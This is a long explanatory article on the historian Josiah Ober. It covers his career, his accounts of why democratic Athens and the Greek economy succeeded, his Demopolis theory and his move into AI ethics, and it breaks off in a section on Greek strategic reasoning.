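# Josiah Ober: from the history of Athenian democracy to the ethics of AI

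## Who is Josiah Ober, and how did the career unfold?

Josiah Ober (born 1953) is an American historian of ancient Greece and a political theorist at Stanford University. For most of his career he has studied the democracy of ancient Athens, including how ordinary citizens ran a large and complicated state and why it did as well as it did. His Stanford University faculty profile, *Josiah Ober*, lists a primary appointment in political science and others in classics and philosophy, and includes AI ethics among the topics of his recent articles.

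Ober, a historian of Athens, came to debates about AI through the general question of how a large group of people can make and keep its own rules when nobody above the group enforces them. Computer scientists face a version of this problem when they design networks of programs that share resources without a central controller, and Ober has published with some of them since 2017. He and the philosopher John Tasioulas have also drawn on Aristotle, who spent much of his life in Athens, for an account of what AI ought to be for.

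### The Athenian democracy

Athens was a polis, or Greek city-state, made up of a self-governing town and its surrounding territory, Attica. Historians usually date its democracy from 508/7 BCE, when a popular uprising expelled a Spartan force and the reformer Cleisthenes reorganized the citizen body, to 322 BCE, when the kingdom of Macedon ended it. Oligarchs, small groups of mostly wealthy men, overthrew the democracy in 411 and 404, but the democrats regained power within about a year each time.

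Power lay with the demos, the body of citizens, which in Athens meant adult free men of citizen birth. There were perhaps 30,000 of them in the fourth century BCE, a minority of the adults in a total population that most estimates put between 200,000 and 300,000. Women, slaves and metics (resident foreigners, some of whose families had lived in the city for generations) could not vote or hold office.

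Any citizen could attend the Assembly, which voted on war, treaties, public spending and much else. In the later fourth century it met about forty times a year, often with some 6,000 men present. A Council of 500 prepared the Assembly's agenda and supervised the officials who carried out its decisions. The city chose the Council's members by lot, 50 from each of its ten tribes (administrative groupings that mixed people from different parts of Attica). They served for a year, and no one could serve more than twice. The city also drew juries by lot, with several hundred citizens on each and 501 in many public cases. They had no professional judge to instruct them, and their verdict could not be appealed.

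A politician in this system had no party organization and usually no office that gave him authority over the Assembly, so he had to persuade it. The regular speakers were mostly rich and well educated, while most of the voters they addressed were neither. Ober's best-known book began with that difference, though he came to it more or less by accident.

### From border forts to Demosthenes

Ober took a BA in history at the University of Minnesota in 1975 and a PhD at the University of Michigan in 1980, where he studied under the ancient historian Chester Starr. He then spent ten years at Montana State University, rising from assistant professor to full professor. His early research was in military history. He studied how Athens defended its land frontier, mainly with forts along the borders of Attica, in the decades after it lost the Peloponnesian War to Sparta in 404 BCE.

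In 1983 the Greek government refused Ober's application for archaeological fieldwork, according to Stanford University's *Josiah Ober’s mission to revitalize democracy and civic education*. He was close to his tenure deadline, when his university would either give him a permanent post or let him go, so he needed a project he could finish without the permit. He had some notes on a speech by Demosthenes, the fourth-century politician and orator. It had struck him as contradictory that Demosthenes, a wealthy man, was publicly attacking privileges from which he himself benefited.

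Roughly 150 speeches of this kind survive from Athenian orators, most of them written for the courts. A speaker who misjudged his audience risked losing, so what rich men chose to tell several hundred ordinary jurors is a fair guide to what the jurors believed and wanted to hear, though some speakers probably polished their texts before circulating them.

After the refusal, Ober's main research shifted from fortifications to democracy, though he did not drop the earlier subject. *Fortress Attica*, his book on the border defenses, still came out in 1985, and he published a chapter on fortifications and democracy in the Greek world as late as 2020. He spent six years studying how elite and ordinary citizens managed to live together in Athens, which led to *Mass and Elite in Democratic Athens* (1989). The American Philological Association, as the main society of classicists in the United States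 was then called, gave the book its Charles Goodwin Award the same year.

The timing also helped the book, because Communist governments were falling across Central Europe in 1989 and people well outside classics wanted to know how democracies take hold. "It made my career," Ober told Stanford University. He had dedicated the book to his father, Nathaniel Ober, a school administrator in Minneapolis during desegregation, "whose praxis helped me to formulate a hypothesis."

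### Princeton, Stanford and the prizes

Ober moved to Princeton in 1990 as professor of classics and chaired the department from 1993 to 2000. A Guggenheim Fellowship funded his research in 1996–97. In 1998 he published *Political Dissent in Democratic Athens*, about the intellectuals who criticized popular rule. From 2001 he was also professor of human values, a title broader than classics.

Ober was applying Athenian history to other fields well over a decade before his papers with computer scientists. In 2003 he and Brook Manville published *A Company of Citizens*, a Harvard Business School Press book on what the leaders of modern organizations could learn from Athens. *The Threshold of Democracy*, from the same year, is a classroom role-playing game in which undergraduates play Athenians in 403 BCE, just after the overthrow of the second oligarchy.

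Ober moved to Stanford in 2006. He served as president of the American Philological Association in 2009 and chaired Stanford's political science department from 2010 to 2013. In *Acceptance Speech*, Ober (2025) said that the kindness of colleagues and students at Montana State, Princeton and Stanford had emboldened him to venture into literature, philosophy and social science.

In 2016 the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics gave Ober its Douglass C. North Research Award. North was an economist who won a Nobel prize for studying how institutions, the rules under which people deal with one another, help or hinder economic growth. Ober had just applied similar reasoning to the Greek city-states in *The Rise and Fall of Classical Greece* (2015). For 2019–20 the University of California, Berkeley appointed him Sather Professor, a visiting post that includes a lecture series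 and ranks among the highest distinctions in classics. He turned those lectures into *The Greeks and the Rational* (2022), a study of Greek thinking about practical reason.

Ober received the Barry Prize in November 2023. The American Academy of Sciences and Letters honored ten scholars with membership and $50,000 each at the Library of Congress, where it announced its launch, according to Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Josiah Ober receives 2023 Barry Prize* (2023). The academy praised Ober in its citation for connecting democracy's sources in classical Greece to its uses in the modern world.

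Ober's largest award is the 2025 Balzan Prize. The Balzan Foundation, a Swiss and Italian body, picks four subjects a year and then looks for a winner in each. One of the subjects for 2025 was "Athenian Democracy Revisited." The foundation chose Ober for his research on the origins and functioning of Athenian democracy, and for his constant comparison with the present, which brought the findings into current political debate (Balzan Foundation, *2025 Balzan Prize*, 2025). The prize is worth 750,000 Swiss francs, and winners must spend half of it on research by young scholars (Balzan Foundation, *2025 Balzan Prizes Awarded in Bern*, 2025). AP (2025) reported 800,000 francs, which looks like a mix-up with the equivalent in euros.

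Christoph Riedweg, the Swiss scholar who read out the citations, told AP that the relevance of the foundation's chosen subject was "more than obvious" at a time when Western democracy was in crisis. At the ceremony in Bern, Ober said that Mogens Herman Hansen, the Danish historian of Athenian institutions with whom he had argued for years, would have been the obvious winner had he lived.

### Civics in place of retirement

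By this time Ober was past seventy and had decided not to retire. Instead, he took a post at the Hoover Institution, a public policy institute at Stanford with a conservative reputation, to work on civic education. He had been a fellow there by courtesy since 2022. In fall 2024 he became a half-time senior fellow, keeping the other half of his appointment in political science.

Ober (2024), in *The Civics Initiative*, traces the work back to 2017, when a group of Stanford faculty agreed that the university was failing to teach students what they need to take part in a constitutional democracy. Stanford University's *Stanford students learn to lead with civic courage* (2025) dates the launch of the Stanford Civics Initiative to fall 2020. The two dates are broadly compatible because the early years were informal, with a few donations from 2018, a part-time lecturer and a couple of courses.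 By 2021 the initiative had a full-time lecturer and three postdoctoral fellows. Ober says the main difficulty was that the money came year by year, so he could not plan ahead and spent much of his own time on fund-raising and office chores.

Its members also helped design a first-year course, "Citizenship in the 21st Century," which Stanford's Faculty Senate approved unanimously in 2021. In winter 2024 about 1,200 students, two thirds of the entering class, took it in seminars of 15. Ober wants all first-year students to take it. The other main activity is a set of more advanced courses, about 45 for 2024–25, in departments from classics to economics and law. Some of the teachers are Hoover fellows, who had not traditionally taught Stanford undergraduates.

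Ober hopes to produce "civic courage," a willingness to voice an unpopular view and to be open to views that are hard to accept, rather than the battlefield courage that Athens required of its citizens. It is difficult to establish whether a ten-week seminar can do this. In the first-year program's surveys, which the Hoover Institution published in early 2026, 82 percent of students felt more open to differing perspectives afterwards, and 72 percent reported never feeling uncomfortable about expressing an opinion. These are self-reports, and they are weak evidence of how anyone will behave as a citizen ten years later. Dan Edelstein, who leads the program, warns against relying too much on such numbers.

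In spring 2024 Ober took the effort beyond Stanford with the Alliance for Civics in the Academy, a nonpartisan network for people who teach civics in colleges and universities. According to Hoover Institution's *Alliance for Civics in the Academy About*, organizations already existed for university presidents and for community engagement, but not for civics instructors. The charter members came from more than sixty universities, among them Harvard, Princeton and Arizona State. Ober told Hoover Institution that the aim was not a standard curriculum. Members must still accept some principles, including free speech, fair presentation of opposing views on controversial topics, and no ideological pressure from the instructor. The alliance has since held regular webinars, including one in October 2026 on civics programs and their critics.

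The Balzan money pays for the newest piece, the Phyle Project. Phyle was a stronghold in the mountains north of Athens. In the winter of 404/403 BCE, while an oligarchy ruled Athens, a small band of exiles held Phyle, rallied other Athenians and later restored the democracy. Ober (2025) notes in *The Phyle Project* that resident foreigners and slaves were among them, whom the restored democracy largely continued to exclude. Prompted by this episode, the project studies how citizens have defended self-government in a crisis or restored it after losing it, and how they should do so. It is meant to bring together work on Greece and Rome, modern history, political theory and political science.

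The plan mainly supports scholars early in their careers. According to Stanford University's *Three-year Research Grant* (2026), twelve scholars within ten years of the PhD each receive $8,000 a year for three years, and applicants needed a nomination. These grants total $288,000, well over half of the roughly $470,000 that Ober has to spend on young researchers. The plan also provides for conferences, a part-time administrator and a committee of senior scholars from the United States and Europe, with the Columbia classicist John Ma as co-director.

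Applications closed in March 2026, and the first fellows were announced in May. The University of Cambridge announced an award to Daniel Sutton, and the University of Manchester (2026) announced one to Alberto Esu, who studies public offices in Greek democracies and argues that narrow, well-defined powers helped those democracies survive. Ober scheduled the first conference for October 2026 at Stanford, by invitation only, so that the fellows could try out ideas without performing for an audience. A public conference is to follow in Athens in 2028, and then a book of essays. Between the two conferences, Ober is due to give the Tanner Lectures at Princeton, a prominent series on human values, on "Civil War/Civic Duty."

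## How does Ober explain the success of democratic Athens?

Ober developed his explanation over three books. In the first, published in 1989, he asked how poor citizens kept control of a state whose leading speakers were rich and well educated. In the second, published in 2008, he took up a question the first had left open, why government by amateurs worked well. In the third, published in 2015, he asked whether the Greek world as a whole had grown rich, and why.

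### How juries controlled rich speakers

*Mass and Elite in Democratic Athens* is in part a reply to Robert Michels, a sociologist who claimed in 1911 that every large organization ends up controlled by a few leaders. Ober argues that Athens did not, even though its leading speakers belonged to the elite, because a politician needed the votes of ordinary men and had to win them again each time he spoke.

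His main evidence is the surviving speeches. In a public trial each side spoke for a fixed time, and the jurors then voted in secret without discussion. The loser could face a ruinous fine, exile or death. Speakers therefore kept appealing to a few beliefs they expected jurors to share: that ordinary citizens judge well as a group, that a rich man should spend money on the city, and that good birth entitles nobody to rule. Ober concluded that the poor majority set the terms of political argument, and that the elite had to compete on those terms.

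Demosthenes' *Against Meidias*, the subject of a 1990s essay by Ober, is a good example. In 348 BCE Demosthenes was paying for his tribe's chorus at the festival of Dionysus when Meidias, a rich political enemy, punched him in the face in the theater. Demosthenes prosecuted him. He had to persuade the jurors that a quarrel between two wealthy men concerned them, so he argued that Meidias had insulted the city by striking a man on public duty.

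Then he described Meidias as a poorer neighbor might see him. Meidias had built a house at Eleusis so big that it put the others in shadow, and he walked through the marketplace with three or four attendants, talking loudly about his drinking cups. Demosthenes was open about his own wealth, listing what he had spent on warships and choruses, and said that Meidias's luxuries did nothing for the majority. He asked the jurors to imagine men like Meidias in control of the state and a poor man on trial before them. Near the end he told the jurors that their power came from the laws, but that laws are only writing, cannot run to help a victim, and have force only if jurors enforce them.

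Everyone in court knew that Demosthenes was no ordinary citizen. Ober calls this sort of performance a dramatic fiction, which speaker and jurors maintained together. It let the city use the skills of educated men while reminding them who was in charge. Aeschines, another enemy, later said that Demosthenes had accepted 3,000 drachmas to drop the case, and scholars disagree about whether he ever delivered the speech. This weakens Ober's argument only a little, since even a draft shows what an expert thought would persuade a jury. But speeches are weaker evidence of how the rich behaved outside court.

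Mogens Herman Hansen objected that Ober overemphasized ideology and neglected institutions. In Hansen's account, the courts were separate from the Assembly and could strike down its decrees and punish their proposers, so he attributed to legal rules much of what Ober attributed to rhetoric. Ober saw jurors and assemblymen as the same demos in two places, and speakers did tell jurors that "you" had voted for wars that the Assembly had approved.

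In *Classical Athenian Democracy and Democracy Today*, Ober (2004) defended the cultural approach against an older constitutional historian, Charles Hignett, and did not answer Hansen directly. He pointed out that *politeia*, the Greek word historians usually translate as "constitution," could have a much broader meaning. One hostile pamphleteer of the fifth century BCE used it for all the cultural and material means by which the many held on to power. Yet Ober spent a good part of the same lecture on an institution, the Council of 500. In *Epistemic democracy in classical Athens*, he went further and said that democratic ideology was essential but "inadequate to explain why or how Athens did so well." This is fairly close to Hansen's position. The two stayed friends, and Ober dedicated the Phyle Project to Hansen's memory.

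### How amateurs made good policy

Control by the poor could have been disastrous for Athens, which relied on officials chosen by lot, had no professional civil service, and faced dangerous rivals. In an essay for Boston Review, Ober estimated that between a quarter and a third of the better-documented Greek states were totally or partially destroyed at some point in their history.

In *Democracy and Knowledge* (2008), Ober argued that Athens did well because it made better use of what its people knew, through three processes. Knowledge aggregation applies useful information and expertise from many people to one problem. It differs from adding up votes, which collects preferences. Alignment coordinates people's efforts using common knowledge, which is what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Codification turns what has worked into rules and records that people can rely on and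 newcomers can learn.

Ober gives the example of an attack by sea. The city needs knowledge of strategy, shipbuilding, public finance and the supply of rowers, and no one person has all of it. A fixed panel of experts would not be enough either, because next year's problem may be a flood. People also have reasons to keep valuable knowledge to themselves. A system that relies on knowledge spread among many people therefore has to reward them for sharing it, make sharing easy, and have a way to sort useful knowledge from the rest.

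In 325 BCE, for example, when Macedon dominated Greece, an Assembly of about 8,000 citizens voted to support a new naval station in the Adriatic to protect trade and the grain supply from Etruscan pirates. It put the Council of 500 in charge of dispatching the ships.

Each tribe's 50 councillors came from demes (villages or city neighborhoods) on the coast, inland and in or near the city. The tribe Pandionis, for instance, had eleven demes. Prasiai, a farming and fishing village on the east coast, sent three men, and the city deme of Kydathenaion sent eleven. Each tribe's team led the Council's work for a tenth of the year. During that time, a third of the team's members were on duty day and night, and ate and slept in a public building.

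No councillor left an account of his year, so Ober invents Poseidippos, a poor man from Prasiai who serves on the first Council in 507 BCE. Poseidippos knows the two fellow villagers on his team well, but none of the other 47 men. At home, everyone's friends are also friends with each other. Sociologists call these strong ties, and they spread news quickly inside a village but bring in little from outside. A weak tie connects two people whose friends do not know each other, and it can carry information from one group to another.

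Poseidippos has daughters to marry off and cannot afford large dowries, so a good reputation matters a lot to him. He makes friends across the team. He learns about pottery from the city men, about growing olives upland from the inland men, and from all of them whom to trust on which subject. The others see that people now consult him, and they copy him. By the end of the year the councillors know where to find most of the knowledge they need to make a decision, and they keep their contacts when they go home. Because repeat service was limited, the city kept training new men.

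The Assembly's decree on the naval station survives on stone and is firmer evidence. It gives orders to some 14 public bodies. The Council was to meet on the dock until the ships had left, and ten new officials were to see that its instructions were carried out. Trierarchs were rich men who had to equip warships at their own cost, and the first three to bring their ships to the dock won gold crowns. To win, a trierarch had to find riggers, rowers and a good steersman quickly, so the prize rewarded knowing whom to ask. A herald announced the winners at a festival, where the whole audience heard the news together. Trierarchs who thought their burden unfair could go to court, and anyone who neglected his duty faced a fine of 10,000 drachmas.

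This decree sets out rules for all three processes, but it doesn't record the conversations in which councillors pooled what they knew. Ober reconstructs those with help from modern research on business firms. Historians also don't know what became of the naval station.

The Athenians also made serious mistakes under this system. Ober treats the expedition to Sicily of 415–413 BCE, in which Athens lost a large fleet and army, as a failure of knowledge. After the oligarchic coups that followed, the Athenians revised their laws and adopted a slower procedure for making permanent laws than for passing ordinary decrees. Ober considers this ability to learn from failure as important as getting a given decision right.

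### Did Athens do better than its rivals?

Ober's theory depends on Athens having been unusually successful. As his first kind of evidence, he ranks city-states and finds that Athens comes first among about 1,000 on every measure he tried, including notable public buildings, how widely other states accepted its coins, and cultural fame. Fame is a weak measure, since so much of the surviving literature is Athenian. A reviewer of Ober's later book, *The Rise and Fall of Classical Greece*, complained in *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* (2016) that he judged the city's performance partly by the length of its entries in a modern classical dictionary.

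Athens was also far from typical. It had silver mines and about 2,500 square kilometers of land, when most city-states had 100 or less. So Ober's second comparison, of Athens with itself over time, is more useful. He scored the state's capacity in each period from its military activity, public building and domestic programs, and scored its democracy from the share of men with full rights, the power of the demos and the authority of law. The two scores rose and fell together, and according to his Boston Review essay, the increases in participation came first. Size can't explain these changes, because the territory stayed the same throughout.

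Silver could also explain some of Athens' success. The mines produced a large windfall in 483 BCE, 25 years after the democratic revolution, and the city then rose as a naval power. Ober uses the same episode to argue that institutions mattered. The Assembly considered paying every citizen ten drachmas, perhaps a month's wages, but voted instead for the politician Themistocles' plan to build warships. Three years later, those ships helped defeat the Persians at Salamis. The historian Herodotus reports that the citizens of Siphnos, an island also rich in silver, shared out the revenue each year and later could not defend themselves against raiders. This is only one contrast, but it suggests that institutions affected how states used their windfalls.

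The other obvious explanation is empire, because in the fifth century Athens took tribute from many other Greek states. Ober replies that a century later, with the empire long gone, the city was as wealthy as ever, had hundreds of warships and was building on a grand scale. The Bryn Mawr reviewer objects that fourth-century Athens was much less successful against other states, whatever the quality of its institutions. They disagree partly because Ober is talking about prosperity and the reviewer about power, and Ober's case is stronger for prosperity.

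Among the roughly 200 states whose constitutions are known to some extent, Ober found that tyrannies tended to do worse, but some democracies did much better than others, so democracy alone does not explain Athens' success. He attributes the difference between democracies to how well their institutions organized knowledge.

P. J. Rhodes, a British historian of Greek institutions, made a more basic criticism. In *Ancient Democracy and Modern Ideology* (2003) he accused Ober of giving up impartial history to advocate democracy. Ober has never hidden that he wants Athens to be useful. In the 2002 lecture, he recommended Athenian practices to anyone unhappy with how her workplace is run. But he thought the Athenian model suited groups of thousands better than groups of millions, and he doubted that it would protect individual rights as modern liberals require. A historian's hopes do not make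 his findings false, but they are a good reason to check the measures he chooses, and the fame rankings hold up poorly when checked.

In *Beyond the Modern Myths of Ancient Athens*, the political theorist Arlene Saxonhouse (2026) makes a related charge against what she calls mythmakers, writers who draw a stylized Athens to support their own politics, whether they admire it or not. New Books Network's *Arlene W. Saxonhouse, "Athenian Democracy"* lists the mythmakers in her recently republished book as Hobbes, Paine, Hamilton, Mill and Arendt, "among others." Ober is not on that list, and a reviewer of the earlier edition, quoted by the bookseller Woodslane, grouped him with Saxonhouse as scholars who mine the Greek past. But in the 2002 lecture Ober said his own portrait of Athens was close to John Stuart Mill's, so her criticism of Mill is relevant to Ober too.

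### Did the Greek world grow rich?

When Ober was a student, most ancient historians thought the Greek economy had hardly grown. The influential historian Moses Finley held that the rich wanted status and land and had little interest in productive investment. In *The Rise and Fall of Classical Greece* (2015), Ober argued that the Greek world, from the Black Sea to Sicily, had five centuries of growth that were exceptional for a premodern economy.

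Ober estimated that the number of Greek speakers grew from some 330,000 around 1000 BCE to 8 to 10 million by 323 BCE, according to a summary on the website of SIOE, an economics society. That is a 24- to 30-fold increase. His other figures are lower, partly because they start later. He gave a 10- to 15-fold increase over about 500 years in Stanford News' *Stanford scholar debunks long-held beliefs about economic growth in ancient Greece*, and a 10- to 20-fold increase from the ninth century to the fourth in a table for the Hoover Institution. On these estimates, consumption per person rose by half or doubled, and in Athens it may have tripled.

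In *Economic Development in Antiquity*, Ober (2022) calculates that consumption grew by about 0.15 percent a year, which is very slow by modern standards but about twice the estimated rate for the Roman Empire at its height. He estimates that about a third of Greeks lived in towns of 5,000 or more by the late fourth century. An Athenian laborer's daily wage could buy 13 to 16 liters of wheat, roughly four times what was needed for bare survival.

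No Greek state left economic statistics, so all this rests on indirect evidence. The population figures draw on an inventory of Greek city-states made in Copenhagen under Hansen, who estimated the size of towns largely from the area inside their walls. Ober relies heavily for living standards on the archaeologist Ian Morris, a Stanford colleague, who found that the typical house had become about three and a half times larger. The other evidence comes from skeletons, wages and buried coins. Some of these indicators are ambiguous. A city may build walls because it is rich or because it fears attack, and hoards of coins survive when their owners hide them in a crisis and never return.

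The Bryn Mawr reviewer called the long statistical series "pseudo-statistics" because the data needed to construct them do not exist. Ober told the Hoover Institution that his estimates were "very rough, but the trend is not in doubt," since every available measure moves in the same direction. This answers the objection well for the direction of change but much less well for the amount, and his numbers are not always consistent. Multiplying the population and consumption ranges in his table gives total growth of 15 to 40 times, but the table lists 15 to 20.

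The pseudonymous economic historian Pseudoerasmus (2015), in *Ian Morris’s calculations about the ancient Greek economy*, finds the productivity growth implied by Morris's figures unbelievable. Output per worker would normally fall when population rises steeply on limited farmland, but the figures have living standards rising by 50 to 100 percent at the same time. Settlement overseas and imported grain would ease the problem, and by 300 BCE only about a third of Greeks lived in what Ober calls core Greece. The Bryn Mawr reviewer says the book also doesn't explain how Athens paid for so much grain.

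### Fair rules, competition and the fall to Macedon

Ober gives two reasons for the growth. First, where citizens made the rules and courts enforced them, a man could invest in tools, trees or a trade with less fear that an official or a powerful neighbor would take the proceeds. Second, about a thousand states competed with one another, and a state that fell behind could disappear, so even oligarchs had reason to copy what worked elsewhere. A shared language, widely accepted coins and harbor taxes that settled at 2 percent made it easy for goods and skilled people to move, so cities could specialize.

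Ober argues that geography and climate cannot explain when the economy rose and declined, because they hardly changed over that period. In *The Rise and Fall of Classical Greece, by Josiah Ober*, Rhodes accepted that open governments can help development, but he still wondered why the Greeks managed it then and not at other times, and he doubted that they weighed costs and benefits as often as Ober assumes. Ober traces citizen government to an old norm against domination but concedes that the origins of this norm "remain obscure," which leaves Rhodes's question about timing unanswered.

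The most useful favorable review is *The Stanford School of Ancient History* by Adriaan Lanni, a legal historian at Harvard. Lanni finds the book persuasive overall, especially on Athens, but less conclusive than Ober might suggest. Too little evidence survives to rank every state by how equal its rules were and compare that with its wealth, and prosperity may have led to fair rules as well as resulted from them. Ober acknowledges both problems. Lanni also doubts that Athenian law was as predictable as Ober's theory requires. Statutes were vague, winners had to collect their own judgments, and jurors considered a litigant's status and public services. Demosthenes appealed to these habits of jurors in *Against Meidias*. Ober's first book treats them as a check on the rich, but in his third they are a reason for investors to worry.

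In *Secrets of the Ancients*, published in New Left Review, the classicist Peter Rose attacks the book's politics. He calls its view of democracy and growth "complacent," describes its tables as "purportedly empirical," and concludes that readers will learn more from it about the ideology of Stanford's classicists than about Greece. The archaeologist John Bintliff (2017), in *Josiah Ober. The Rise and Fall of Classical Greece*, similarly writes of an "ideological flood." Ober says openly in the preface that democracy and the rule of law promote growth today, but Rose objects that he takes this link for granted.

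Slavery is the harder objection. The Bryn Mawr reviewer asks why the exploitation of perhaps a third of the population should not explain why so many others lived well, and notes that the book's index has a single entry for slavery. Ober's best reply, in the earlier Boston Review essay, is that successful and unsuccessful Greek states both had slaves, so slavery cannot explain the difference between them. This reply would be stronger if they had all relied on slaves to the same extent. Athens had an unusually large number, many of them in the silver mines, and the Athenian writer Xenophon proposed buying thousands more to support the citizens. A theory of why Athens was rich should at least include an estimate of how much its slaves contributed.

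Ober argues that the openness that helped the Greek economy also helps explain why the city-states lost their independence. Experts in war and finance sold their services across the Greek world, and Macedon could hire them too. An exiled Athenian politician, Callistratus, had already doubled its kings' income from harbor taxes. Philip II, who became king around 360 BCE, combined Greek military and financial methods with central command and Macedon's large supply of men and metals. He defeated Athens and its allies at Chaeronea in 338. Even the Bryn Mawr reviewer found this part of the book persuasive.

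The city-states survived their defeat, however. Many were well fortified and expensive to besiege, so the Macedonian kings who followed often bargained with them and left them much of their self-government. Ober thinks this is why so much of Greek culture lasted long enough for Rome to adopt it.

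## How did Ober's theory of self-government reach computer science?

Ober found in Athens an answer to one of the best-known arguments against democracy. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes claimed that people can live in safety and reasonable comfort only under a sovereign who enforces the rules and stands above them. Athens did well without such a sovereign for about 180 years. But it also had slaves, kept women out of politics and put Socrates to death for impiety, so a skeptic could reply that its democracy depended on conditions nobody would want back. A skeptic could also argue that it worked only because Athens was small.

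Ober responded by inventing a state without these features, which he called Demopolis. He developed it from lectures he gave at Cambridge in 2015 and published it as *Demopolis* (2017), which is more political theory than history. Also in 2017, he began publishing with engineers who design systems of programs that make their own rules.

### The rules of Demopolis

Demopolis has a large, mixed population inside fixed borders. Its founders disagree about religion and morals, and Ober assumes only that they are moderately rational, sociable and attentive to their own interests. They want three things from a state: security, enough prosperity to make plans beyond survival, and freedom from tyranny, meaning that no person or faction holds all the power. They can want these for different reasons. In *What Makes Democracy Intrinsically Valuable*, Ober told the interviewer Andy Fitch that one founder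 might hate domination, another might just want to be left alone, and a third might be an "(Oscar Wilde-type) aesthete" who can't stand tyrants' parades.

The founders then adopt three rules, according to Wikipedia's *Demopolis* article. The rule on participation requires every citizen to spend time on public questions, vote, pay taxes and help enforce the law, because otherwise everyone would leave the work to someone else. Under the rule on legislation, citizens make further laws by majority vote when they can't all agree. The rule on entrenchment bars the majority from passing anything likely to leave the state insecure, poor or autocratic, such as a law stripping a minority of citizenship. Ober calls the resulting system basic democracy.

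Some welfare also follows from these rules. Someone who is struggling to eat has no time for meetings, so the citizens must make sure everybody can afford to take part. Ober reaches this conclusion without a theory of who deserves what, and he leaves any further redistribution for the citizens to debate.

For the rules to work, citizens need freedom of political speech and association, since people who can't speak or meet can't govern. They also need political equality, because a few people with much more influence than the rest would soon be in charge. Ober's more original claim is that they also need civic dignity, which means that others treat them as fit to take part in public decisions and don't humiliate them or treat them like children. Black men in the American South had a constitutional right to vote from 1870, but officials and neighbors made voting degrading and dangerous. Ober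 sees the Voting Rights Act of 1965 as a victory for civic dignity, even though its supporters often used the language of universal human rights.

Ober argues that even a selfish citizen has a reason to defend someone else's dignity, because a bully who gets away with humiliating one person may pick on him next. Even a racist therefore has a reason to defend a fellow citizen of another race. This seems too optimistic. The argument works where people can imagine changing places with the victim. Most white Southerners could not, and for most of a century they tolerated the humiliation of their Black neighbors, or joined in, without becoming the next victims.

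Self-government also takes a lot of time, so Ober has to explain why anyone would choose it over a competent autocrat who provides the same safety and comfort. He answers partly, as he did for Athens, that free citizens invest more and pool more of what they know. He also appeals to human nature. Ober finds that Hobbes, who wrote *Leviathan* to refute Aristotle, still agreed with him that reason, language and complex social life are distinctively human. He argues that only a democracy lets everyone use these abilities on the decisions that matter most. He compares a person living under a tyrant to a cat that gets warmth, shelter and petting but never leaves a small cage.

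Many people would find committee work confining, but Ober says that people who have served on a jury often tell him how much it meant to them. Residents of Demopolis who don't want the duties of citizenship can decline it. They keep the protection of the law but may have to pay higher taxes.

A modern state is too big for everyone to vote on everything, so the citizens of Demopolis can elect representatives. They must still be able to take back power and legislate for themselves if they have to. Ober thinks the threat alone may keep representatives honest, but it is credible only if the citizens know how to govern, which is one reason civic education matters so much to him.

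### Why democracy comes before liberalism

Ober uses "liberalism" mainly to mean the moral theory of the American philosopher John Rawls and his successors, with its commitments to personal autonomy, human rights, fair distribution and a state that stays neutral on religion. Democracy is about two thousand years older. In *Demopolis*, Ober argues that democracy also comes first logically, because it is an answer to the question of who rules, which people can settle before they agree about justice.

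Ober compares liberal values to a building and democracy to its foundation. Democracy can last without shared morals because it is what game theorists call an equilibrium, in which each citizen does best by keeping the rules as long as the others do. A moral commitment to justice doesn't give a purely selfish person a reason to keep them.

Ober is a liberal and prefers liberal democracy, but he wrote the book partly for people who aren't liberals, such as members of a devout society who want to get rid of a tyrant but keep their state religion. If they think that democracy requires secularism, they may give up on both. He told Fitch that policy makers who could not tell the two apart were partly to blame for the bad results of recent American interventions in the Middle East.

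The historical half of the argument depends on what the Greeks meant by *demokratia*. In "The Meaning of Democracy in Classical Athens" (2017), a chapter of the book, Ober compares the word with other Greek names for regimes. *Monarchia* and *oligarchia* come from *arche*, a public office, and indicate whether one person or a few hold office. *Kratos* means power, and Ober argues that in the names of regimes it meant the capacity to get things done. On this reading, *demokratia* meant the whole citizen body's capacity to act, and "majority tyranny" was a hostile definition that critics had attached to it by the middle of the fifth century BCE.

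The political theorist Daniela Cammack disagrees. In *The Dêmos in Dêmokratia* (2019), she argues that the demos was the ordinary people, who, unlike the political elite, had power only as a group, and that democracy put them above that elite. Ober's own *Mass and Elite in Democratic Athens* provides good evidence for her reading, because it describes how ordinary jurors restrained rich speakers.

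The journal *Polis* published several responses to *Demopolis* in 2019, and the title of one, *Liberal Ends, Democratic Means?*, suggests a worry about circularity. Liberals prize free speech, equality and freedom from tyranny, so Ober may have started by assuming a good part of the liberalism he arrives at in the end.

He had already answered this in the book. The citizens need free speech and equality to keep tyrants out, whether or not they value them for their own sake. A devout woman can support political freedom because it stops a tyrant from interfering with her worship. Demopolis could also establish a state religion, which Rawls's liberalism rules out. This answer works well for the founders' motives, but the institutions would be harder to keep apart. A state with an official religion has to decide whether an attack on the clergy is political speech or blasphemy, and a majority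 making that decision can silence its opponents.

Liberals can also complain that basic democracy permits too much. Ober told Fitch that democracy itself has no principled answer to who should be a citizen, and requires only that everyone whom the dominant culture imagines as a citizen should be one. He includes the United States of the Jacksonian era, when slavery was legal and citizenship was in effect limited to white men, among the modern regimes that might reasonably qualify. Demopolis, by contrast, offers citizenship to every long-term resident. But that follows from the belief that taking part in politics is good for human beings as such, and a culture that doesn't extend this belief to women or slaves could keep all the other rules.

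Reviewers were mostly favorable. Roslyn Fuller, in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, welcomed the separation of democracy from liberalism but disliked the jargon. The historian Alain Duplouy was more suspicious of the whole project. He wrote in *La Vie des idées* (2019) that Ober's books had helped to set up Athenian democracy as a model of civilization, much like Ernest Renan's nineteenth-century "Greek miracle."

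### Did the Greeks think strategically?

The citizens of Demopolis act strategically, meaning that each considers what the others will do before choosing. Mathematicians and economists formalized this kind of reasoning in the twentieth century. In *The Greeks and the Rational* (2022), Ober claims that Greek writers already understood it well, though without the mathematics.

One of his examples is Herodotus' story of Deioces, a clever man who wanted power. He lived among the Medes, a people of what is now Iran, when they had no king. He made a name as a fair judge in his village, and soon people from other villages brought their disputes only to him. Then he quit, saying he could not keep neglecting his own affairs. Robbery and disorder spread, and the Medes met and decided they needed a king. They chose Deioces, who demanded a palace and a bodyguard, got both, and became a remote and severe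 ruler.

The story can be read as a game between the Medes and Deioces. The Medes would most like Deioces to judge for free, then to have a king, then disorder. Deioces would most like to be king, and would rather mind his own business than judge for free. As long as he keeps judging, the Medes have no reason to offer him anything. Once he stops, they have to choose between disorder and a king, so they choose a king. Deioces can work this out in advance, so he stops. Game theorists call this backward induction, which means reasoning from the last choice in a game back to the first.

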